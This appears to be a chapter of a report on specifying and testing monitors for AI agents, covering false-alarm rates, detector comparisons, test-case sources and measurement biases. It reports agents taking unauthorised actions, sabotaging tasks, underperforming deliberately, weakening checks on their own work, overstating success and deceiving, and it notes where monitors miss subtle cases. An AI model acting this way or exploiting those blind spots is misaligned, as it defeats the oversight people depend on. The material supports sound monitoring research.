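Suppose a monitor checks every step an agent takes and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless steps. If a session has ten steps, the monitor has ten chances to raise a false alarm. The chance that it stays silent at any one step is 95%, so if the steps are independent, the chance that it stays silent throughout is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or 59.9%. The other 40.1% of harmless sessions contain at least one false alarm. For a false positive rate p per step and n steps, the rate per session is

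1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Steps in the session | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless sessions with a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

Steps in a real session are rarely independent. A harmless session about computer security may look suspicious at every step, while one about formatting a spreadsheet never does. The rate per session can therefore be anywhere from p to n × p (capped at 100%). For ten steps at 5% each, the range runs from 5%, if the same few sessions set off the monitor at every step, to 50%, if every false alarm falls in a different session. The company should measure the rate per session rather than guess it, because counting is easy.

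Gao argues that a test of individual steps can't replace a count of interrupted sessions, however large the test is. Two monitors with the same false positive rate per step can interrupt very different numbers of sessions.

The choice of unit also affects measured sensitivity, and usually makes the monitor look better than it is. A tool that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would flag 40.1% of the ten-step sessions that contain an unauthorised action, mostly by raising an alarm on some other step. The company should therefore count a hit only if the alarm points to the unauthorised action, or if a reviewer who opened the session would find that action.

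### How many false alarms the company can afford

Gao describes two ways to set a limit. An operator can cap false alarms and catch as much as possible under that cap, or assign values to hits and false alarms and look for the best balance.

A budget can come from the number of alarms that staff have time to read. Suppose the company's reviewers can read 500 alarms a month. A monitor with 90% sensitivity gives them 90 correct alarms, which leaves room for 410 false ones. The company has 999,900 harmless sessions a month, so the false positive rate must not exceed 410 ÷ 999,900, or about 0.04% per session. If each session has 50 steps, a false positive rate of 0.0008% per step (one false alarm in 125,000 steps) is low enough to guarantee that the monitor stays within this limit, whether or not the steps are independent.

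A limit of 0.04% would fill the queue in an average month and overfill it in about half of all months. If alarms arrived independently, the company would need to plan for an average of about 465 a month to stay under 500 in 95% of months, which lowers the limit to about 0.037%. Real alarms tend to come in bursts, for example after a software update, so a sensible company would set an even lower limit.

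The limit also depends on a guess about how often agents misbehave. If they took 300 unauthorised actions a month instead of 100, the monitor would raise 270 correct alarms, and the reviewers would have time for only 230 false ones. Raising the threshold in response would make the monitor miss more unauthorised actions just when there were more to catch, so the company would do better to have extra reviewers on call.

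Computer security researchers worked through the same problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small office network with 1,000,000 log records and two attempted break-ins a day. One security officer, who also had other duties, handled the alarms. Axelsson assumed that each event left about ten records, so there were 100,000 events a day. If false alarms were capped at 100 a day, the false positive rate could be at most 0.1% per event.

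But at that rate, at most two of every 102 alarms would be real, and Axelsson thought that nobody would bother to respond to the alarms. He argued for a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000, which would give one false alarm a day alongside the two real ones. He based this on his judgement of how people behave rather than on a measurement, but it suggests that a company should set a minimum precision as well as a maximum number of alarms. At the invented company's limit of 500 alarms, 18% would be correct. Making half of the alarms correct would require a false alarm rate of 0.009%.

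### What a false alarm costs

Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the usual rule, which is to treat only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. That happens when the probability of disease is above

harm of treating a healthy patient ÷ (that harm + benefit of treating a sick one).

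*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a cancer where missing a case does four times as much harm as performing an unnecessary invasive procedure. The patient should have the procedure if their risk of cancer is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%.

For a monitor, the probability that matters is the chance that an alarm is correct. Suppose the company thinks missing an unauthorised action is 50 times as bad as reviewing a harmless session. Reviewing an alarm is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 1 in 51 chance (about 2%) of being correct. With 90 correct alarms a month, the company could accept up to 4,500 false ones, a false positive rate of 0.45%. That is about ten times as many as its reviewers can handle, so on these figures the company should consider hiring more reviewers.

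Now suppose an alarm automatically suspends the employee who was running the agent, and the company considers a wrongful suspension ten times as bad as a missed event. An alarm must then have at least a 10 in 11 chance (91%) of being correct. The company could accept at most nine false alarms a month, a rate of 0.0009%. This limit is 500 times stricter than the one for reviews, although the monitor and the target are the same. Each response to an alarm needs its own requirement, because a monitor that is fit for choosing which sessions to review can be unfit for punishing employees.

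These limits apply to the average alarm, so a batch can be worthwhile overall even if its lowest-scoring alarms are not. A company that knows how likely alarms are to be correct at each score should apply the rule to each score separately.

How bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case is a judgement, and people will disagree about it. Decision curve analysis therefore calculates a test's net benefit over a range of thresholds, so readers can look up the result at the threshold that matches their view.

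*When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* applies the cost rule to a hypothetical conference that rejects papers flagged as machine-written. Of the authors who submit, 40% do their own thinking and much of their own writing, 40% leave most of the thinking and writing to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. The conference wants to reject only the second group, and considers a wrongful rejection twice as bad as accepting a paper from that group. It should therefore reject flagged papers only if more than two-thirds of them come from the second group.

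The detector in this example is almost perfect at recognising machine-written text, so it flags nearly everyone in both groups that used AI to write. Two-thirds of the flagged papers come from authors who left the thinking to AI, which is exactly the minimum share needed to justify rejecting a paper on the flag alone. If authors with their own ideas who used AI to write made up 25% of the total instead of 20%, and those who wrote for themselves made up correspondingly less, the share would fall to 62% and the flag alone would no longer justify rejection. It would also be insufficient if a wrongful rejection were three times as bad as a wrongful acceptance, because the required share would rise to 75%.

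The proportions are invented, but the example shows that a tiny false positive rate can't make up for measuring the wrong thing. Nearly all the wrongly rejected authors did use AI to write, so a more accurate detector of AI writing wouldn't help them. A conference that forbids machine-written papers, regardless of who had the ideas, doesn't have this problem, because the detector measures what the conference forbids.

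### Comparing detectors under a policy cap

A university or publisher that has chosen a limit still has to compare products whose scores mean different things. A score of 0.8 from one text detector may be much stronger evidence than 0.8 from another. The working paper *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) proposes a "policy cap" to solve this. The institution chooses the highest false positive rate it will accept, finds the threshold that keeps each detector within that rate, and compares how much machine-written text each one misses. Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian and Imas work, explains that the institution should then check that the miss rate is acceptable too.

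Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including news articles, blog posts, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. They had four language models write matching passages and ran all the passages through three commercial detectors and an older open-source one, RoBERTa. The table gives the share of passages by one of the models, Claude Opus 4, that each detector missed.

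| Cap on false positives | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 51.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.35% | 23.0% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 13.7% | 2.9% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 96.8% |

Pangram came first at every cap, but second place depended on the cap. Originality.ai did better than GPTZero at 0.5% and 5%, but worse at 1%. An institution that asked which of the two was better in general would not get a useful answer.

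GPTZero missed every machine-written passage when its false positive rate was capped at 0.5%, but almost none when the cap was 1%. Its false positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Apparently it scored about 14 human passages as high as machine-written ones, so it could avoid flagging them only by flagging nothing. A buyer with a 0.5% cap should reject it and a buyer with a 1% cap might be happy with it, even though the two caps differ by only one human passage in 200.

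This test has too few passages to check the strictest cap, a false positive rate of 0.01%. A single false positive among its 1,992 passages is already a rate of 0.05%, and Pangram and Originality.ai each had one. Jabarian and Imas also chose the thresholds using the same passages they used to report results. Gao's contract would require choosing the thresholds on separate passages, and the detectors might then do somewhat worse.

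A cap on the average rate of false flags can also hide unfairness to particular groups. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors at their default settings on 495 passages written by people. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of them, or 4%, so it would have met a cap of 5%. But 16 of the 19 were among the 165 passages of fiction, a rate of 10%. Gao suggests applying the cap to the group with the highest rate instead, which protects fiction writers but requires enough test cases from every group.

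A tool that meets the cap can still miss more AI text of one kind than another. Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none of Epoch's human passages and missed at most 1% of AI texts written from a simple prompt, but they missed 10% and 11%, respectively, of those where a model imitated a particular author's style.

Where misses are worse than false alarms, an institution can reverse the method by capping misses and comparing false positive rates. The invented company could require every product to catch at least 90% of unauthorised actions, then choose the one that wastes the least of its reviewers' time on false alarms.

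### Which measure to put in the requirement

Vendors and researchers often summarise a monitor's performance in a single number, and some of these numbers depend heavily on how many bad cases the test contains. F1 is a common one. It combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity).

Guan and colleagues use a score called g-mean², which is sensitivity multiplied by the share of harmless cases not flagged. This is the geometric mean of the two rates, squared to penalise failures more heavily. The table shows four measures at different base rates for the same monitor, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

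| Measure | Half of cases bad | 1% bad | 0.01% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| g-mean² | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |

As bad cases become rarer, accuracy rises and F1 falls sharply, even if the monitor stays the same. Accuracy is a reasonable metric only if the test has the same base rate as real use and false alarms and missed cases are equally bad, which is seldom true of monitoring.

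F1 also needs a test with a realistic base rate. It then gives a fair idea of whether alarms will be correct and whether the monitor will catch much. It works for comparing two monitors on the same cases, but poorly for comparing AI models that misbehave at different rates. *CoT monitorability*, a blog post about choosing between F1 and g-mean, describes five hypothetical models that a monitor watches equally well, with a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% for each. F1 makes the best-behaved model look the hardest to monitor. It is 0.99 for the model that misbehaves 90% of the time. For the one that misbehaves 1% of the time, the post gives 0.33, though its formula gives 0.66.

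F1 ignores the harmless cases that a monitor correctly doesn't flag, so it can also give a useless tool a high score. If 99.9% of the test cases are bad, a monitor that flags everything gets an F1 above 0.99. Its g-mean² is zero, because it flags every harmless case.

So g-mean² is the better choice when base rates differ. Flipping a coin for each case scores 0.25, since it catches half of the bad cases and leaves half of the harmless ones alone. But a monitor can score below 0.25 and still be more useful than coin flips. One that caught 20% of unauthorised actions and never raised a false alarm would score 0.20, and the invented company would much prefer it to coin flips that flagged 500,000 sessions a month.

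But g-mean² weights both kinds of error equally. As *CoT monitorability* points out, a monitor that catches 64% of bad cases with no false alarms gets the same score as one that catches 80% and wrongly flags 20% of harmless cases. At the invented company, the second monitor would raise about 200,000 false alarms a month.

Net benefit does take account of how much a hit matters relative to a false alarm. It divides the number of false alarms by the number that one hit is worth, then subtracts the result from the number of hits. If one hit is worth 50 false alarms, the company's monitor with a 1% false positive rate has a net benefit of 90 − 9,999 ÷ 50, or about −110 hits a month, so the company would be better off without it. At a false positive rate of 0.1% the net benefit is 70, and at 0.01% it is 88. Net benefit is the best guide to whether a monitor is worth having, provided that the company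 can agree on how many false alarms a hit is worth and knows roughly how often its agents misbehave.

Sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate is usually the most practical measure for a requirement. It doesn't change with the base rate, so testers can add as many bad cases as they need, and the company can set the false positive rate from its review capacity or costs. The harmless cases have to come from real traffic, because a rate measured on unusually easy or difficult ones would put the threshold in the wrong place. Guan and colleagues note that researchers often calibrate monitors this way on ordinary traffic, but they left that step to future work.

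The invented company could now replace "detects misbehaviour" with a testable requirement. At a threshold fixed before the test, the monitor must flag at least 90% of sessions in which an agent changes, deletes or sends data without permission, or tries to, and must do so before the command runs. At the same threshold, it must flag no more than 0.037% of harmless sessions from the company's own traffic. These limits on sensitivity and false alarms rule out both a monitor that never raises an alarm and one that flags every session.

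## Finding test cases whose true answer is known

The invented company wants a monitor that flags at least 90% of the sessions in which an agent acts without permission. To test whether a product does this, the company needs sessions that contain such an action, sessions that don't, and a reference standard (an independent source of the true answer). Two people could provide the reference standard by each reading a session alongside the server logs and deciding whether the user had given permission. They must not see the monitor's verdict, and they should settle any disagreement before the session becomes a test case.

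### Where target events come from

Bad sessions are the hardest test cases to find, because they are rare and some have gone unnoticed. A company can get them from five sources.

| Source | Realism | Certainty of the label | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past incidents | High | High after an investigation | Few |
| Staff reports | High | Moderate until someone checks them | Few, and mostly obvious |
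| Seeded cases | Depends on the testers' skill | High | As many as the testers can make |
| Models trained to misbehave | Low to moderate | High for what the model did, low for why | Almost unlimited |
| Full review of a random sample | Highest | As good as the reviewers | Very few if the event is rare |

Past incidents are real, but they include only what somebody found. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, contains 10,919 records of AI agents working on software and research tasks. METR wanted cases in which agents had cheated or deliberately underperformed, but found only about 170 natural cases of any relevant behaviour. It found many of these by looking for anomalous scores and for words such as "cheating" and "hack". A monitor that flags the same words would therefore do well on these cases, but might still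 miss an agent that cheated without using them.

Investigating an incident thoroughly can also be slow and expensive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. They went through roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in API credits. Companies also usually change their monitors after an incident, so catching the same incident again is weak evidence that a monitor would catch the next one.

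Staff reports take almost no effort to collect and come from real use, but people report only what they notice. METR (2026) explained that its own staff overlooked illicit use of about $600,000 in API credits because they were accustomed to heavy usage and strange error messages, many of them spurious, and because the internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that had hit a rate limit. Staff reports can show that a monitor misses something obvious, but not how much it misses overall.

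Testers make seeded cases themselves, so they know the true answer before they pass a case through the monitoring system. For *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), researchers generated 120 bundles of financial audit documents and planted errors in some of them. The 100 planted errors were statistically indistinguishable from the clean baselines, which the researchers could discover only because they knew where the errors were. With real documents, the same results would have looked as if there were few errors to find.

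The weakness of seeded cases is that they can be unrealistic. METR found no deliberate underperformance in its existing records, so it instructed models to produce some, which gave it 1,505 cases. The models often wrote in their reasoning that the user had told them to sabotage the task, which would have revealed the answer to a monitor. METR had another model delete those remarks and edit all the other reasoning in the same way, so that traces of editing would not identify the bad cases. Even so, METR warns that the prompted cases are often obvious. The best monitors caught 80–90% of bad runs at a false positive rate of 5%, but METR considers a strong result on this dataset neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks.

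Tempting an agent to misbehave is usually better than ordering it to. *ScopeJudge* (2026) gave agents security-testing tasks in which the most direct solution crossed a stated boundary, such as a ban on touching a particular computer. An agent could cross the boundary, find another way or report back. Experts then labelled every command as inside or outside the boundary. The study used models from five developers, because a company may replace its agent with another firm's model and keep the same monitor. The situation is still artificial, but the agent's decision isn't scripted, and agents that stay within bounds supply harmless cases that closely resemble the bad ones.

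Anthropic has used a similar method to look for harmful behaviour. Its researchers write simulated workplaces, run models in them and read the transcripts by hand. They publish a transcript as a case study when it contains compelling evidence of misbehaviour. This rule suits case studies, but a test set chosen the same way would leave out the borderline cases that a monitor is most likely to get wrong.

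Developers can also train a model to misbehave, for example whenever a particular phrase appears in the prompt. They can then generate thousands of bad sessions and as many good ones from the same model. A monitor that detects the trained behaviour in these sessions may still miss the same behaviour in a model that developed it another way. This is a particular concern for probes, because the model's internal activity may differ.

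A full review of a random sample avoids the selection problem because every session has the same chance of being read. It is the only source in the table that can show how common the target event is. But at the invented company, one session in 10,000 is bad, so reviewers who read 500 random sessions a month would find a bad one about every 20 months.

Random samples work much better when the behaviour is common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions of coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of the agent weakening a check on its own work, and about 2% a severe case of it overstating its success. At that rate, 500 sessions would contain about ten cases of each. A language model labelled the sessions, a second model argued against every severe finding, and people spot-checked the results. Almost half of the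 severe cases of weakened checks came from a single user. A monitor that handled that user's projects badly would look much worse than it was, so a tester should count the users and tasks the cases come from as well as the cases themselves.

For most companies, the practical choice is to measure sensitivity mainly on seeded cases and use past incidents to check those cases. If a monitor catches 95% of the seeded cases but only half of the past incidents, the seeded cases are probably too easy. OpenAI and Anthropic both test the monitors of their internal agents with synthetic attacks. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, argues that the resulting detection rates are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones.

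### Harmless cases

The company should take harmless sessions from its own traffic, where they are plentiful, because the 0.037% limit on false alarms applies to that traffic. Testers who write harmless sessions themselves also tend to make them too tidy. Real users change their minds, paste in error messages and make harmless requests that look alarming, such as asking an agent to delete a folder called "important".

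Reviewers can open every alarm from these sessions and decide which ones are correct. They don't need to read the other sessions, because a session that causes no alarm can't add to the number of false alarms. If the company skips this review and treats a month of traffic as harmless, it will count the monitor's 90 correct alarms as false, which adds 0.009 percentage points to the measured false positive rate, a quarter of the limit.

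Mislabelled cases distort results more when the target event is common. METR's dataset includes 8,229 runs that METR presumes are benign but has not read. METR expects about 6% of them, or roughly 490, to be mislabelled. If those 490 runs do contain bad behaviour, a perfect monitor would flag them all and appear to have a false positive rate of about 6%. METR therefore reported its monitors' results only on the runs that people had reviewed, including 1,014 that they had confirmed as benign.

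A random sample of traffic may contain few of the sessions most likely to cause false alarms, so the company should also collect acceptable sessions that closely resemble bad ones. For its monitor, the best examples are sessions in which the agent deletes or sends data with permission, because the action is the same as in a bad session and only the user's earlier message makes it acceptable. The Transluce researchers wrote similar exceptions into their rules, under which an agent has not misbehaved if it skips a check because the user explicitly told it to, or if it reports success after running the tests and seeing them pass.

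Even people can find it hard to judge whether a user has given permission. In one session, an agent repeatedly bypassed a review rule while the user, who apparently didn't object, kept asking for more changes. The user may have been happy to skip the usual process. The Transluce researchers had their judge mark a session as a "tough call" if repeated judgements would split about evenly. A company can do the same and report the monitor's results with and without those sessions.

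Look-alikes need a separate result, because mixing them with ordinary traffic in a test set distorts the false positive rate. Suppose the look-alikes are authorised deletions, which make up 1% of the company's sessions, and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of them and 0.02% of everything else. Its false positive rate in real use is then about 0.04%. On a test set made up half of look-alikes, it would be about 1%, or 25 times as high. The company can use the 0.04% to estimate how many false alarms to expect, and the separate 2% to see that users making authorised deletions are much more likely to be wrongly flagged, and annoyed by it, than other users.

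### When the true answer depends on intentions

Some buyers want a monitor that detects deception. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on why the model said it as well as on what it said. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples they need to test such a monitor.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. A model is not deceiving anyone if it gives a wrong answer because it is mistaken, or because it has simply learned to produce that answer in response to a cue. A deceptive answer could have exactly the same wording, so whoever labels the answer has to say what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

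Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they treat a system as having a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. Someone who knows two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions can often work out the third. Biologists can do this with animals because they have a fair idea of what animals want. If a hungry dog ignores a bowl, it probably doesn't know there is food in it. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, so many combinations fit the same behaviour. The model's apparent beliefs also change with the prompt. And in an ordinary conversation its statements are its only actions, so no other behaviour could contradict them.

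Smith and colleagues identify three problems that this causes in existing tests.

**Conditioned behaviour.** A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. One way to tell is to see whether it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical. Smith and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It could have been planning to conceal its reasons or just have learned a habit. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit because the training was so narrow, but finding out would take further experiments.

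**Role-play.** In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. After an incident, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, and described its own rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label this answer dishonest. But the answer may be fiction, and novelists don't deceive their readers by writing things they know to be false. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, and all but one rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. Gemini often attributed them to an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking the question may have made the models more suspicious.

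**Changed beliefs.** Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini then introduced itself as Qwen, and it was very hard to get it to say otherwise. A message telling it to stop role-playing did not work, although such a message almost always worked on the MASK characters and also worked when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself, so the answer was honest but wrong. A researcher who established the model's beliefs in one conversation and assumed they still held in the next would have labelled the answer a lie.

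A label can also be wrong simply because the labelling procedure misses a lie. In another MASK scenario, a visitor asks whether a church's staff know about a rodent problem. The model admitted that they did, then invented reassuring details about where the rodents were. MASK's procedure labelled the answer honest because it checks only one fact, and the model had not lied about that one. An automated rater that read the whole conversation rated the answer deceptive. When the two disagreed like this, Smith and colleagues often agreed with the rater. But they can't use the rater's verdicts as the true answers, because the rater would then score 100% by definition.

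Smith and colleagues considered five ways around these problems. One is to look for known falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a deceiver must be able to knowingly say false things. But testers still have to establish what the model believes. A model can be trained to say false things by reflex, a prompt can change what it believes, and it isn't clear whether a line of fiction should count as false.

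Another method is to take labels from the model's chain of thought. If its written reasoning includes a plan to mislead the user, the label is rarely in doubt. Smith and colleagues think this is sound for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. But the method labels every deception without written evidence as honest. A tool could then get a perfect score just by spotting talk of deception, and the score wouldn't show whether it could detect anything else. Future models may also do more of their reasoning without words.

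Researchers could instead fine-tune a model to lie, or to hold a particular false belief. This produces plenty of examples, but fine-tuning mainly shapes what a model does and may only create another reflex. Researchers also have to test whether the belief took hold, as they would with any other model, because earlier work found that such training sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible. If they also train the model to hide the belief, testing for it becomes harder. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect what the model does as well as what it says.

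They are more hopeful about studying real-world deception by agents that run commands and edit files. An agent's actions can contradict its statements, which is much better evidence of deception than two contradictory statements. But in real situations, behavior that looks deceptive also has more possible innocent explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there at all.

Lastly, a detector trained on simple cases might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, and machine learning models have generalized in similar ways before. But they object that nobody can check it without genuine examples of strategic cases, and a company would want some evidence that the detector works before it paused a product because of an alarm.

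They don't think the problem is insoluble, and one of their proposals needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally good players play a game in which lying sometimes helps, and only one of them has the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector provides useful information. The designers would have to make sure that the detector isn't just recognising which role a player has, because in some games a player's role almost determines whether they will lie.

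The invented company avoids most of this by defining its target as an action taken without permission. Its reviewers can tell from the records what the agent did and what the user allowed, and they don't have to know whether the agent meant to conceal anything. A company that buys a "deception detector" should ask what the models in its test cases did, and treat the result as applying to that behaviour.

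### What agreement with staff reports shows

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors its own coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the company had run the monitor for five months on tens of millions of agent sessions. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and had also found incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

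That is somewhat reassuring, since a monitor that missed what employees could see for themselves would be a poor one. But GovAI points out that we can learn little from the result if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents take 100 unauthorised actions, of which 40 are obvious and 60 subtle. The monitor catches all the obvious ones and 20 of the subtle ones. Employees notice and report only 20 of the obvious ones. The monitor has then flagged 100% of the actions employees reported, but its sensitivity is only 60% because it missed 40 of the subtle ones.

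The additional incidents show that employees miss things, but not how many incidents both the monitor and the employees missed. If anything, they make the employees' reports look like a weaker reference standard.

OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff deliberately provoking misbehaviour as a test. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level. This could mean that serious misbehaviour didn't occur or that the monitor missed it, and the alert counts don't show which. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly in a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI noted that this test is easier than real use in several respects.

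### Estimating the events that nobody found

Epidemiologists have a method for estimating how many cases are missing from their records. It is called capture–recapture, and it needs two lists of cases from different sources. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the formula:

estimated total = (cases in list A × cases in list B) ÷ cases in both lists.

Suppose the invented company doesn't know how many unauthorised actions its agents took last month. Its monitor found 60. A separate team, which couldn't see the monitor's alarms, searched the server logs and found 40. Thirty actions are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40 ÷ 30 = 80. The two lists together contain 70 different actions, so about ten are on neither list.

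The monitor's sensitivity is the number of unauthorised actions it caught divided by this total, 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. *The Czech Surveillance System for Invasive Pneumococcal Disease, 2008-2013* evaluated the reporting of a bacterial disease in the same way. A simpler way to reach 75% is to note that the monitor had caught 30 of the 40 actions the team found. If those 40 are a fair sample of all the unauthorised actions, the monitor catches three-quarters of the total.

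OpenAI's comparison with employee reports has the same form. If the monitor catches every reported case, the formula gives it a sensitivity of 100%, even if it missed cases that no employee reported. The estimate is reliable only if the reported cases are a fair sample of all cases.

The French study sets out four conditions. The two lists must be independent, so that appearing on one doesn't make a case more or less likely to appear on the other. Every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. The researchers must be able to tell when two entries refer to the same case. The population must not change between the two searches, which is easy to ensure here if both cover the same month's sessions.

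The equal-chances condition is the most likely to fail, because actions that are easy for the monitor to spot are often easy for people to spot too. The table shows a company with 120 unauthorised actions where the two searches produce the same totals as before.

| | Obvious actions | Subtle actions | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Found by the monitor | 36 | 24 | 60 |
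| Found by the separate team | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Found by both | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Estimate from the formula | 40 | 80 | 80 |

The formula estimates a total of 80 when applied to all actions together, which puts the monitor's sensitivity at 75%. The true total is 120, so the sensitivity is actually 50%. The two searches are independent within each group, so applying the formula to each group separately and adding the estimates gives the right total. The French researchers also made separate estimates for different groups of deaths when their two sources covered those groups differently. To use this method, the company must know which features make an action hard to find. Splitting the actions into groups also leaves small numbers in each, so a difference of one action can change an estimate considerably. If the two searches had found four subtle actions in common instead of three, the estimate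 for that group would have fallen from 80 to 60.

Separate estimates don't account for actions that neither search could find. If agents also took 40 unauthorised actions on a system that keeps no logs, the true total would rise to 160, but both searches would find the same actions as before, so the estimates would stay the same.

Medical researchers often encounter such shared blind spots. Doctors are less likely to test for or report mild whooping cough in older patients, so those cases tend to be missing from several records at once. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* therefore uses an estimator that gives a lower bound on the total. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, because researchers can't tell from two sources alone how far they depend on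 each other. But extra sources help only if they have different weaknesses. A second language model reading the same transcripts would probably be a poor independent check, but searching database backups for missing records might be a good one.

Errors can also make the monitor look worse than it is. If the separate team skips sessions that the monitor has already flagged, fewer actions appear on both lists and the estimated total rises. Failing to match two entries for the same action has a similar effect. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites the warning that researchers can't directly test whether the sources are independent or whether every case had the same chance of appearing. In monitoring, the bigger worry is usually that the monitor and the team miss the same actions, so the company should normally read the 75% as "probably no better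 than 75%".

### Two biases from medical testing

Researchers who study medical tests have long known that a poor choice of patients can make a test look better than it is. Two of the biases they look for are especially relevant to monitors.

Verification bias arises when researchers check the true answer mainly for people who tested positive. Doctors have a good reason to do this if the check is surgery, and so do companies, which can't read everything. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that at one company, automated monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and humans review about 50 of them. People there learn very little about the unflagged transcripts.

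If the invented company checks only flagged sessions, it will know only about the bad sessions that the monitor caught, so the monitor's sensitivity will appear to be 100%. The company can correct this by also reading a random sample of unflagged sessions and scaling up the misses it finds. Suppose reviewers read every flagged session and 1% of the rest for ten months. They would expect to confirm 900 hits and find one miss. Each session in the 1% sample stands for 100, so that one miss represents about 100 misses and the sensitivity is about 90%, not the 99.9% that comes from dividing 900 by 901. An estimate that depends on a single miss is very uncertain, and even this sample would mean reading about 10,000 unflagged sessions a month, so the company needs seeded cases as well.

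A related mistake is to let the test's own result influence what is recorded as the true answer. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe*, a review of blood tests for Lyme disease, found that the most common problem with the reference standard was that researchers had used the blood test results to help decide who had the disease. Only three of the 75 studies reported that the people assessing the test didn't know the patients' disease status. In the same way, a monitor can look more accurate than it is if reviewers see its score or explanation before they label a session.

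Spectrum bias arises when the people in a study don't represent those who will take the test in practice. *Diagnostic accuracy of fine needle aspiration biopsy for detection of malignancy*, a plan for a review of studies on thyroid lumps in children, gives the example of studies that include only patients who had surgery. The bias also commonly arises when a study compares people who are clearly ill with people who are clearly healthy. All 57 Lyme studies with this design had a high risk of bias because it leaves out patients who are hard to diagnose. *Diagnostic accuracy of severity measures of ICD-11 and DSM-5 personality disorder* warns that this design can exaggerate both a test's sensitivity and its ability to clear people who don't have the condition.

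Suppose a monitor catches 95% of blatant unauthorised actions and 50% of subtle ones. If 90% of the test cases are blatant, its measured sensitivity is 90.5% and it meets the company's requirement. If only 40% of real cases are blatant, its sensitivity in use is 68%, even though the monitor is the same and every test label was correct, because the mix of cases is different. Results on test cases from cooperative systems may also not hold for a system that tries to avoid detection.

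Testers can create spectrum bias if, to keep only cases with a certain answer, they drop sessions that two reviewers disagree about. The remaining cases have better labels but are easier, so the monitor's score goes up. The company should keep the disputed sessions in a separate group, label each one by a rule that it wrote before the test, and publish the monitor's result on that group alongside the main result.

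## Measuring the error rates

The company now has sessions with known answers, so it can count how many the monitor gets wrong. It should follow the steps of the test in a fixed order, because a tester who can adjust the tool after seeing the results will usually end up with good results.

### Lock the threshold, then test once

1. Fix the version of the monitor, including its instructions and any language model it runs on.
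2. Choose the threshold using one set of cases, called the calibration set.
3. Write the threshold down and stop changing it.
4. Run the monitor once on a separate test set.
5. Report the number of cases behind every rate, with an exact interval.

Vendors can update a text detector without telling anyone, so Epoch AI recorded which version of each detector it tested. Without that record, a buyer can't tell whether a published error rate applies to the version now on sale.

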